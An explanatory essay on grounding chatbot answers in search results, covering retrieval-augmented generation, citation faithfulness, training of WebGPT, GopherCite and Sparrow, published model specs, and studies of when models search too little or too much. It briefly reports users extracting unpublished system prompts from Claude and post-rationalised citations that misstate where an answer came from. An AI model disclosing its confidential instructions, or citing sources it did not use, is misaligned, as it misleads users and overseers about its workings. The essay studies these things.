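# Grounding chatbot answers in search results, and what happens when the chatbot ignores them or says more than was asked

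## How a chatbot with search produces an answer, and what grounding means

A search-augmented chatbot uses a language model that can query a search engine and read the results before it answers. The language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece, working out each piece from the text already in its input. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all search the web this way, and their makers present search as a remedy for out-of-date and invented answers. Search only partly solves these problems. A chatbot can find the right page and still give an answer that the page contradicts, cite a source that doesn't support the sentence, or write four paragraphs when one line would answer the question.

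### Memory and its cutoff

Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. These weights also store whatever facts the model has learned from its training text. This store is the model's memory, which researchers call parametric knowledge, and it ends at a date called the training cutoff. Anthropic's specification page, *Claude Fable 5.1*, gives June 2026 as that model's cutoff and September 1, 2026 as its release date, so its memory was already about two months old at release. Anthropic also commits not to retire the model before September 2027, when its memory will be more than fourteen months old. OpenAI's comparable page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives April 30, 2026 as that model's cutoff.

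A model's weights don't mark which facts have expired. If an office changed hands after the training cutoff, a model without search will tend to give the old name, in the same tone it uses for the boiling point of water. Such an answer is stale, meaning that it was true when the model was trained but has since become false. Anthropic warns in its help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that its models may lack accurate information about anything after their cutoffs.

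Retraining a large model every time the world changes costs far too much, so researchers looked for ways to keep some of the knowledge outside the weights. The name that stuck, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They complained that developers could not easily revise a model's memory or see where a given answer had come from, and that models sometimes "hallucinated", meaning that they produced fluent statements with no basis. Their system paired a language model with a searchable copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words. One network turned every passage into a vector (a list of numbers), another did the same for the question, and the system fetched the passages whose vectors best matched the question's. The language model then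 read the question together with each fetched passage. To choose an answer, one version of the system computed

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

where the sum runs over the handful of best-matching passages. The first factor is how relevant the passage looks; the second is how likely the model is to write that answer after reading it. An answer that several relevant passages make likely therefore beats one that rests on a single marginal passage.

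Lewis and colleagues also tested what happened when they swapped the text the system searched. They listed 82 world leaders' posts whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one, first using a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and then a 2018 copy. With the matching copy, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the other year's copy, it named 12% and 4%. The model's weights were the same throughout, so replacing the text was enough to update its answers.

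The system still drew on what the language model had memorized, though. When it wrote quiz clues about Ernest Hemingway, the retrieved passages steered it to the start of a book title, and then the influence of any particular passage faded. The model could finish the title from memory, since the same model without retrieval could complete *The Sun Also Rises* when given only "The Sun". Mixing retrieved text with memory is useful when the two agree, but it causes many problems when they don't.

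### From question to cited answer

The 2020 system searched the same frozen encyclopedia for every question. Later systems, with OpenAI's WebGPT among the first, let the model write its own queries to a live search engine. Today's products don't always search. Given a question, the model outputs either the start of an answer or a request for a search. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, lists what should trigger a search in Claude, namely recent events, current prices and scores, facts about people or companies that may have changed, and explicit requests to look something up. It also lists what should not, such as established science, coding concepts and creative writing. OpenAI tells developers that a question about something past the training cutoff will typically trigger a search. Developers can make searches more or less likely through their instructions, so two products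 built on the same model may differ in how readily they search.

The model then writes the search query. In Google's worked example, the user asks "Who won the euro 2024?" and the model sends "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". The wording of the query affects which results come back. If a user asks when the library in their town opens and the query leaves out the town's name, the search can return the hours of a library in another town.

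The search engine returns a list of pages, each with an address, a title and usually a snippet, which is a few lines from the page. Sometimes the snippet contains the whole answer. When it doesn't, some systems can look further. OpenAI's reasoning models, which produce intermediate working before they reply, can open a page from the list or look for particular words inside it, then search again based on what they have read. Anthropic says that finding a single fact usually takes one to three searches, and comparing several things usually takes ten or more.

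At this stage the model reads retrieved evidence, which is the snippets and pages that the system has placed in its input for the current question. They sit in the context window, the stretch of text that a model can process at once, alongside the question, the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation. A page that isn't placed there has no effect on the answer. In the basic version of Anthropic's search tool, every result goes into the context window, relevant or not. In newer versions, the model first writes and runs a small program to filter the results, and only the filtered results go in. OpenAI lets developers choose a low, medium or high amount of result text, and limits the context window for web search to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), even for models that can otherwise hold more. A search can therefore find the right page without the relevant sentence reaching the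 model.

As the model writes, both the retrieved text and what it learned in training influence every part of the answer, and the learned knowledge can't be turned off. Training and instructions can make a model rely on the retrieved text, but nothing in the mechanism forces it to.

Chatbots return citations with the answer, in slightly different formats. Anthropic's citations include the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited passage. Google's give the positions of the first and last characters of the part of the answer that each source is supposed to support. OpenAI keeps a separate list of every page consulted, which is often longer than the list of pages cited. Some of those pages may have contributed nothing to a particular sentence, so a long source list is weak evidence about that sentence.

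### What "grounded" means

Google calls its product "Grounding with Google Search" and the last step of its workflow a "grounded response". Here "grounded" means that the system ran a search, the model processed the results, and the answer came back with links. In a stricter usage, an answer is grounded only if the retrieved evidence supports all its factual claims, where a claim is a statement that someone could check on its own. An answer can meet the first definition without meeting the second.

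The stricter usage needs a definition of "supported", and the most careful one comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) calls this standard Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A statement *s*, made at a time *t*, is attributable to a passage *P* that the system offers as its source if an ordinary listener would, with some chosen level of confidence, agree to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

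Rashkin and colleagues' running example is a conversation about the Beatles guitarist George Harrison. A user asks how old he was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". That reply can't be checked on its own because it doesn't identify "he" or the occasion, so the researchers first expand it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released". The source passage gives his date of birth, February 25, 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, but not his age at the time. The reply still passes because any listener can work out his age from the two dates.

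How much inference to allow is a matter of judgment. Another of their examples pairs a passage listing the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, with the statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the listener has to know already that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the passage supports the statement, which is presumably why the definition includes a "chosen level of confidence".

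The time *t* matters because the truth of a statement can change with time. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and is true now, though the date of death in the sources has not changed. Every answer with "today" or "currently" in it also depends on when it is given.

AIS is deliberately narrow. Rashkin and colleagues do not assess whether the source is correct or of good quality, and they leave relevance and repetition to other measures. Researchers have since developed various ways to score support, by hand and by machine, and most of them are narrow in the same way.

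### True, supported, and produced by the source

A claim is supported when the cited page backs it up, whether or not the page is correct. If a newspaper misprints a date and the chatbot repeats it with a link to the newspaper, the chatbot's claim is supported but false. A claim can also be true even though the cited page doesn't support it.

It is harder to tell whether the model took a claim from the source it cites. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. The model has retrieved two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. If it cites the nightlife page, the answer is true but the citation is bad, and a reader who follows the link will notice. If it cites the first page, it may have taken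 the answer from there, or it may already have had "Berlin" in memory and cited the page because it agreed. The second case is called a post-rationalised citation, and it looks the same to the reader as the first.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Many other papers use "faithfulness" for support alone. To test for a causal effect, Wallat and colleagues suggest changing the relevant information in the document. If the answer stays the same, the model is presumably drawing on something else. Lewis and colleagues in effect ran this test on a whole encyclopedia when they swapped copies of Wikipedia, but a user who sees only one answer can't run it.

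If a model answers from memory and then finds a page that supports its claim, this matters little to a user who checks the citation. It matters more when nobody checks, and with complex legal or medical documents, where Wallat and colleagues point out that checking takes real expertise. In those cases people rely on the citation as a reason to trust the answer, but the model deserves only as much trust as its memory, and will seem reliable only until the facts change.

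### One question, four replies

Suppose that on Saturday, December 5, 2026, a user asks a chatbot when the fictional Alder Road Library closes today. The chatbot searches, and the first snippet, from the local council's website, gives the opening hours since September: 9 am to 7 pm on weekdays, 10 am to 4 pm on Saturdays, and closed on Sundays. Before September, the library closed at 5 pm on Saturdays, and the model learned that older time because its training data ended in June.

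A grounded reply would be "Alder Road Library closes at 4 pm today", with a link to the council's page. Under AIS, this expands to a claim about December 5, 2026, a date that does not appear on the council's page. The listener can infer the claim from the timetable and a calendar, much as with Harrison's age. The date must also be in the model's input, or the model cannot pick the right line of the timetable. The timetable is enough support for an ordinary Saturday, though a very strict listener might want to rule out a special closure that day.

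Now suppose the reply is "It closes at 5 pm today." The model has given the outdated time from memory and ignored the correct time in its input. A user who arrives at half past four finds the doors locked. Adding a link to the council's page would make things worse, because the wrong time would appear to come from the council. If the hours had not changed, the reply would have been true and the council's page would have supported it, so the model's failure to use the search results would have gone unnoticed until the next timetable change.

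The padded reply gives the correct closing time, 4 pm today, then adds that the library opened in 1911 with money from a local mill owner, that it has a fine collection of maps, and that Saturdays can be busy, so it is best to arrive early and bring a library card. This is over-answering, which means adding material that the user did not ask for and does not need in order to use the answer. The user has to read all of it to be sure that none of it qualifies the closing time. Each added claim could also be wrong, and the model probably supplied the details about the mill owner and the maps from memory, since the snippet contained neither. Even if the council's page had included the history, and every factual claim in the reply could pass the AIS test, the reply would still be too long. Google's sample answer about Euro 2024 over-answers a little. Asked only who won, the model names Spain and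 adds the score, the losing finalist and Spain's record number of titles, with a citation on each sentence, though few people would mind the score. A note that the library's doors shut to new visitors at 3:30 would be worth adding, because someone planning a visit needs it.

The last reply is "Opening hours can vary, so please check the library's website", with a link. It contains nothing false and hardly any claim that could be checked against the search results, so it would lose almost nothing on a measure of grounding. But the referral is needless, because the search results gave the closing time and the chatbot still sent the user to look for it. On Christmas Day, if the results gave only the ordinary timetable, the same reply would be sensible.

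## How chatbots are trained and instructed to answer from sources

The developers' earlier choices largely determine which of the four library replies a user gets. A language model trained only to continue text does not habitually look things up. Developers train it further to do so, using examples and ratings of good answers, and this changes the model's weights. They also place written instructions, called a system prompt, at the start of each conversation. The prompt changes only the model's input, so a company can rewrite it in an afternoon.

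### WebGPT's text browser

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) introduced much of the approach used to train chatbots to answer from sources. The team started with GPT-3, which could write fluent paragraphs but had never used a search engine. They wanted it to answer open-ended questions, most of which they took from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Lewis and colleagues had worked on finding better passages for a given question, but Nakano and colleagues used Microsoft's Bing for that and worked on teaching the model to use Bing as a person would.

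GPT-3 could read only text, so the team built a browser that turned each web page into text. At every step the model received a summary containing the question, the passages quoted so far, the actions already taken, the part of the page in view and the number of actions left. It had to reply with a single command: search, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. Any other reply had no effect but still counted as an action. After each reply the model got a new summary, which was its only record of what it had seen.

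One example in the paper uses the question of how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. The past actions listed are a search for "how to train crows to bring you gifts", a click through to a birdwatching site, a quotation and a return to the search results, and 96 actions are left. According to the quoted sentence, crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to humans.

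Quoting mattered more than the other commands because the only page text the model had when it wrote its answer was what it had quoted. The browser saved a quotation, with the page's title and domain, only if it found the same words on the page. Browsing ended when the model gave the command to stop, or when it used up its actions or its allowance of quoted text. The model then received the question and the saved quotations, and wrote its answer from those. It could also still use whatever GPT-3 had memorized about crows, since that was in the weights.

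### Demonstrations, ratings and the best of 64 answers

At first GPT-3 could not use the browser because it could not produce valid commands. The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser, then trained the model to issue the command that the person had issued in each situation. This method is called behaviour cloning.

A model that only copies people is unlikely to become much better than they are. The team therefore gathered about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person read two of the model's answers to the same question, each with its quotations, and judged one better or called them equal. About 16,000 of these went into training a reward model, a second network that reads a question and an answer with its references and produces a single score, *r*. The scores have a fixed meaning, which is that the chance of a person preferring answer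 A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

For each question, the largest version of WebGPT, with 175 billion weights, then produced 64 answers, and the system kept the one with the highest score. People preferred that answer to a single attempt by the same model 68% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that this helps because 64 attempts cover many more websites, and the reward model scores what they found after the searches are finished. They also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights so that its answers earn higher scores. People preferred the resulting answers to those from a model trained only by imitation 58% of the time, but reinforcement learning added little when the system already chose the best of 64 answers.

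Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, with ties counted as half, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the team removed the citations so that they would not reveal which answer was the machine's, and hired new raters, who got only minimal instructions. Nakano and colleagues consider the 56% more meaningful because the raters in that test could check both answers against quotations. Many Reddit questions also attract only a few low-effort replies, and people there ask for an original explanation more than for something already on the web. WebGPT's lead over people using the same browser was narrow, and the two were about equal on factual accuracy.

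The quotations were included largely to help raters judge the answers. Checking a claim about crow behaviour from scratch may take expertise, but most people can tell whether a quoted passage supports it. Raters also agree with each other more often when they judge claims this way. However, training then rewards passages that raters find convincing, even if they don't represent the evidence fairly. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions.

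Nakano and colleagues also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. Asked whether a person who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT answered that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". The paper presents this as a case of relying on an unreliable source. GPT-3 without a browser answered the same question with "I have no comment".

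WebGPT still beat GPT-3 on this test overall, and its remaining invented statements were mostly errors in paraphrasing or combining what it had read. But Nakano and colleagues worried that the references they had trained it to give made its answers look more authoritative, so that people would rely on wrong answers too.

### LaMDA, GopherCite and Sparrow

WebGPT collected evidence before writing an answer, whereas Google's LaMDA, a model for open-ended conversation, drafted a response first and then checked it. Thoppilan, De Freitas, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, defined groundedness as the share of responses that authoritative sources could support, counting only responses that made claims about the outside world. They had crowdworkers use a search tool to check and rewrite the model's statements, then trained the model on both the searches and the rewrites.

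In use, LaMDA drafted a reply from memory and then produced either a search query or a final message to the user. When someone asked the age of the tennis player Rafael Nadal, the draft gave 31, the tool returned 35, and the final reply gave 35. The draft was outdated, like the answer a model without search would have sent. The tool also returned web addresses, which LaMDA learned to pass on as links. After this training, about 73% of its responses that made claims about the outside world were grounded.

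In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz, Mikulik and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's GopherCite to answer questions with quotations from sources. They sent each question to Google Search, put text from the results into the model's input, and had it write a short answer followed by a document title and a quotation. While the model wrote the quotation, the software allowed only text copied exactly from the document. "Verified" in the title therefore means that the quoted words appear in the document. Human raters judged whether the quotation supported the answer, and the team trained a reward model on those judgments, much as OpenAI had.

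Raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions people had typed into Google, and for 67% of a set from "Explain Like I'm Five". The system could also decline to answer when the reward model gave its best answer a low score. When it declined the third of questions with the lowest scores, the figures for the rest rose to 90% and 80%.

An exact quotation can still mislead. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The quotation is real and in a sense supports the answer. Because of cases like this, Menick and colleagues treat citation as only one part of making a system trustworthy.

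DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, combined evidence with rules of conduct. Glaese, McAleese, Trębacz and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, thought that asking raters only which of two replies was better gave too vague a signal. They wrote 23 rules, such as not claiming to have a human body and not giving medical advice, and asked people to try to make Sparrow break a specific rule. They trained one reward model to predict which reply people would prefer and another to predict whether a reply broke a rule. For factual questions, Sparrow could search Google and show the passage it had used beside its reply. Raters judged these replies plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

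The 73%, 80% and 78% figures come from different questions and different instructions to raters, so we can't use them to rank the three systems. I think it matters more that in these projects, as in WebGPT, people rated each answer by looking at it next to its evidence. Raters can then see whether the evidence supports the answer, but not whether the model got the answer from it, so a post-rationalised citation earns as much reward as one the model actually used. Developers have since changed their training methods a good deal, and automatic graders now do much of the rating.

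### What OpenAI asks for in its Model Spec

Ratings shape a model without leaving a written account of what it is supposed to do. OpenAI publishes such an account, the *Model Spec* (2025), and revises it from time to time. The version of October 27, 2025 is good evidence of what OpenAI wants from ChatGPT but weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves, since it states that OpenAI's production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

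Each rule in it has a level of authority. Users can override a "user-level" rule only with an explicit instruction, but a "guideline" can also be overridden by hints in the conversation. Text from web pages and other tools has no authority, so the model should normally ignore any orders in a retrieved page while still using the page for information.

Under its user-level rule on accuracy, OpenAI wants every factual claim to be correct. When the model is not confident enough, it should look the matter up with a tool, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. If it is unsure of a detail that the answer doesn't need, it should leave the detail out. That last instruction would remove the mill owner and the map collection from the padded library reply, provided that the model detected that it was unsure of them.

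Expressing uncertainty is a guideline. The rule of thumb is to mention doubt whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does, and more plainly when a mistake would be costly. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The list ranks the possible responses but doesn't specify how much better one is than another. A model that is 70% sure of an answer can't use the list to decide whether to answer or decline, because that depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

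One worked example is about the population of Paraguay. The approved reply searches the web and gives 6,972,807 as of January 2025. The rejected reply gives 6,109,644, from the 2022 census, which OpenAI says is probably out of date. So the model should search even though it remembers a figure from a reliable source. The approved reply calls its seven-digit number an approximation, which doesn't fit well with OpenAI's advice, a little further on, to use round numbers for uncertain quantities.

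The 2025 version gives reasons for both longer and shorter replies. OpenAI wants replies to be "thorough and detailed", informative and educational, and to deliver finished work, such as a complete email, rather than a fragment. But it warns that redundant or uninformative text wastes the user's time and the developer's money, and that a reply that runs into a length limit may break off unfinished. Under a separate rule, replies should be direct. When the user asks for the capital of France, the approved reply is one sentence naming Paris, and the rejected one covers France's location, history and cuisine before naming the city.

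On October 29, 2026, OpenAI published a reorganised version of its Model Spec. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argues that models which take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The new version has five headings: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, and care includes doing work that people can rely on. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance. The German site KIberblick reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) that, according to the company's list of changes, style should depend more on users' preferences.

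The 2025 version put its advice on length under the heading "Use appropriate style" and covered accuracy and uncertainty under other headings. Honesty is now one of the five main values, and most of the written detail on style is gone. This may be an improvement for users who have asked for one-line answers, but those who have expressed no preference depend more on the model's judgment of what a library question calls for.

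In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Model Spec with its predecessor and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He objects that the retired material included whole sections headed "Love humanity" and "Be curious", which he does not regard as matters of style. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits, as it did with the earlier version, that its models do not yet fully follow the text.

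### Claude's instructions, published and extracted

Anthropic also publishes instructions, in the form of system prompts. A system prompt is the text given to the model at the start of a conversation, so it shows how the product is instructed more directly than a statement of intent does. On its page *System prompts*, Anthropic explains that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions used with web search on.

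Outsiders know about those instructions only through copies that users extract by getting the chatbot to print them. Nobody outside Anthropic can compare such a copy with the original. A model may paraphrase, skip a passage or fill a gap with something plausible, and different users may have different prompts. The wording below on when to search and how to cite comes from these copies and is unverified.

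In copies of the instructions attributed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Claude is to answer most questions from its own knowledge first. It should search for information that is newer than its training cutoff or changes rapidly. Where a search might help but isn't obviously necessary, it should answer and then offer to search. This saves time and computing, and it suits questions whose answers rarely change, such as how photosynthesis works. But if a user asks when a library closes, Claude could easily reply, "It closes at 5 pm. Would you like me to check?", which leaves the user unsure whether 5 pm is correct.

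Copies of the instructions attributed to the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, are firmer about topics that change daily or monthly, such as prices and news, for which Claude should search immediately. It should answer directly when information changes yearly or more slowly, and in doubtful cases it should answer and offer a search. However, how often a fact changes is a poor guide to whether it has changed since the training cutoff. A library timetable changes perhaps once a year, so on a literal reading the model could still give last year's hours from memory.

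By 2026, the test in the extracted copies is closer to that second question. Claude is instructed to search before answering, without asking permission, when the answer could have changed since its cutoff. The examples include deaths, elections and who currently holds a position. The earlier test handled officeholders badly, because someone can hold an office for ten years and be replaced tomorrow. Anthropic's public developer documentation describes similar search triggers, which makes the general direction of the change believable but doesn't confirm the exact wording in the extracted copies.

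Under the extracted citation rules, Claude should cite a source for every specific claim that follows from the search results, and cite no more of the source than the claim needs. If the results contain nothing relevant, it should tell the user so and cite nothing. This comes close to the strict sense of a grounded answer, at least for claims taken from the results. The rules don't require a citation for claims the model adds from memory, so readers have to notice that one is missing.

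The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the published prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 when the newer one appeared in September. He found that Anthropic had added an instruction to keep responses "focused, brief, and concise". Disclaimers should be short, most of the reply should go to the main answer, and an explanation should be a high-level summary unless the user specifically asks for depth. This wording comes from the version for chats without search, and only Anthropic can confirm whether the same lines appear when search is on.

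Willison found the unpublished part almost by accident. He asked Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that the published prompt no longer mentioned, and got a description of the tool's rules anyway. He then asked where the rules came from. According to the model's answer, further blocks follow the core prompt, depending on which features are on, and these include guidelines for web search and citation. A model's account of its own input is not strong evidence, but this one agrees with Anthropic's statement that other versions exist.

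Another line in the published prompt shows why the version matters. Under this line, Fable 5.1 should answer as a highly informed person in June 2026 would if talking to someone from the present date, which the system fills in automatically. That is about the best policy for a chat without search, since such a person would know that half a year had passed and that timetables change. When the council's page is in the model's input, the same policy would be a mistake, because the model should answer from the page. The published text doesn't cover that case.

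### Where the instructions pull against each other

The clearest conflict is between completeness and brevity, which OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 by listing competing considerations for longer and shorter replies. Those lists use "informative" and "uninformative" without reference to what the user asked. A library's founding date is informative, for example, but it is no use to someone standing outside in the rain. Another section handles this better, calling for shorter answers when the user "has a simple question with a factual answer". Under a third section, however, the model should find "just the right facts, anecdotes, and framings" to make an answer engaging. The rules in these last two sections are both user-level, so neither outranks the other, and mentioning the mill owner breaks the first while arguably satisfying the second.

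Honesty sometimes requires a chatbot to say more than was asked. OpenAI's 2025 rule against lying covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, so even a one-line reply about the library should mention a 3:30 last entry, if there is one. The 2026 version may encourage more additions. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to "relevant information" or "overlooked consequences". OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender may regret. A warning seems reasonable there, but a model that applied the idea to every small question would be tiresome.

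Keeping answers short also makes it harder to be open about doubt. Anthropic asks for short caveats, and OpenAI asks for more explicit ones as the stakes rise. A single sentence can be both brief and candid, as in "4 pm today, though the council's page doesn't mention the holiday schedule". This is harder when search results disagree, because attributing each claim to its page and noting which page is newer takes several sentences. The quickest way to shorten such a reply is to pick one page and drop the others.

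The use of quotation has changed a lot since GopherCite. Menick and colleagues wanted exact quotations because readers can check them quickly. Anthropic's published prompt for Fable 5.1, as Willison reproduces it, forbids Claude to reproduce passages from books and articles "in whole or in part". He suspects that the timing was related to a lawsuit by music publishers. The model therefore has to paraphrase its sources, and Nakano and colleagues found that most of WebGPT's remaining errors came from paraphrasing. Anthropic's search tool for developers partly addresses this by returning a short extract from the cited passage separately from the answer, so an application can show the original words beside Claude's paraphrase.

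## Deciding to search and reading what comes back

A model may have written instructions on when to search, but it must apply them to each question itself, and no separate component checks what it has learned. It under-searches when it relies on memory for a question that needs fresh evidence, and over-searches when it looks for evidence that can't improve the answer. After searching, it must choose whether to answer from the snippets or open a page.

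### What sets off a search

Models differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 prompts from real users to models from four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Training made a bigger difference than instructions. The researchers swapped the instructions among three OpenAI models, using copies of the system prompts that outsiders had extracted. o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's, while GPT-5.3-chat went only from 140 to 169 with o4-mini's.

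More searching did not reliably produce better answers. On the prompts where GPT-5.3-chat had chosen to search, its answers averaged 3.50 out of 5 for factual accuracy, against 2.81 for the same prompts with search turned off. Claude, which searched about six times as often, averaged 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. The scores came from a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. Its scores were within one point of human graders' only 67% to 77% of the time, so Claude's small drop means little. But a model that searches on most prompts will search on many where the results add nothing.

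The wording of a question also affects whether a chatbot searches. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions about news published after their training cutoffs. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98% and 99% of the questions that contained a time cue, such as "latest", "today" or a recent year, but on only 82% and 77% of those without one. So a chatbot is probably more likely to search if a user asks "When does Alder Road Library close today?" than "When does Alder Road Library close?", although the timetable is equally likely to have changed.

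Even a search on the right topic may not help. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, distinguish between need, which means that the model can't answer well enough unaided, and utility, which is

utility = score with search − score without search

Models described 500 people, places and other subjects drawn from real chats, once without search, once with compulsory search, and once choosing for themselves whether to search. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, compulsory search improved 44% of the answers that had needed help and worsened 32% of those that were already good. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it chose for itself and searched on 32% of the questions. Someone who knew both outcomes in advance could have reached 0.94 by searching on 39%. GPT-5.5 therefore searched about as often as it should have, but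 often on the wrong questions. Part of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is luck, though, because picking the better of two answers after seeing their scores also takes advantage of chance differences.

Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to predict, from the internal states of six open models, when each model needed help. For most of the models, these predictions were more accurate than the model's own statements about whether it needed help. A model's internal states evidently contain some information about gaps in its knowledge, but this information doesn't reliably affect its behavior.

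### Searching too little

A chatbot that doesn't search the web can deny that a recent event happened. After the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about the capture, and some gave badly wrong answers. One reply began "That didn't happen", according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

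*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) measured how often models search when their memory is out of date. Kale took dated questions, such as who ran a certain company in 2021, and rewrote them to ask about the present. Kale kept the 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' training cutoffs, so that memory could supply only a stale answer. In the revised version of the study, with tests from August 2026, GPT-5-mini searched on 87.5% of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91.0%, GPT-5 on 92.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 93.9%. Every answer given without a search was wrong. These search rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because the rewritten questions used phrases such as "currently" and "as of now", and Pathirage and Srijomkwan found that cues of this kind encourage searching.

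A model can also answer that it lacks enough information without searching for more. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions and answered 38 of those correctly. On 90 of the other 152, it chose the option "not enough information to answer". Its instructions were to search only for current information or obscure facts, which may have made it search less. The study is preliminary, and its software had faults. One fault recorded a search for every question put to Gemini, so the comparisons leave Gemini out.

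Overall accuracy on Kale's questions ranged from 61% to 71%, and most of the wrong answers came after a search. Two annotators sorted a sample of these failures by cause. In many cases, the query left out something essential. For example, when asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, a model searched for "OKF CEO" and named a later chief executive. In many others, the query was good but the sources were poor or out of date. Misuse of good evidence was the rarest cause, accounting for at most 17% of any model's failures. In one case, a model named Tokyo as the latest summer Olympic host even though it had a list of host cities that included Paris in 2024.

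Models were right less often when they searched twice than when they searched once. A model is more likely to search again when the first results are unhelpful, so this doesn't show that the second search made answers worse.

### Searching too much

A question about an old fact may still need a search, because a model can't recall everything in its training text. Kale also asked 783 questions about facts from before the models' cutoffs, and GPT-5-mini searched on 607 of them. Searching corrected 246 answers that were wrong with search off and spoiled 26 that were right, though judging by date alone would have classed all 607 searches as unnecessary.

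Search also made the models' stated confidence less reliable on these questions. Without search, the average gap between GPT-5-mini's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. With search, the gap was 0.27 and the model was overconfident, even though it was right much more often. All four models showed this pattern. A search tool could therefore lead users to trust a chatbot's stated confidence when it is less reliable.

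Over-searching is clearest when no search can answer the question. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, collected three types of such questions. Some have unknown answers, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. Some rest on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Others leave out something essential, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" means the country's capital or the US state's. The researchers counted abstention, including asking the user to clarify, as correct for these questions. They matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar wording and length, for a total of 1,188.

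Across nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, it lowered the rate of correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop comes from Hermes3-3B, a very small model whose abstention rate fell from about 61% to 28%. The rate also fell for most of the other eight models, but usually not by much. Their average drop was about 2.5 points, and one of them improved slightly.

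Xie and colleagues attribute this to what people write down. Web pages and encyclopedias mostly record what people know, and seldom contain statements that a question has no answer. A search about the 2030 World Cup returns plenty of text about the World Cup, from which a model can easily put together an answer. The researchers used a judge model to sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Only 13% to 22% indicated there was none. Models abstained at least 89% of the time when every document they retrieved indicated that there was no answer, but less than 20% of the time when every document seemed to support one.

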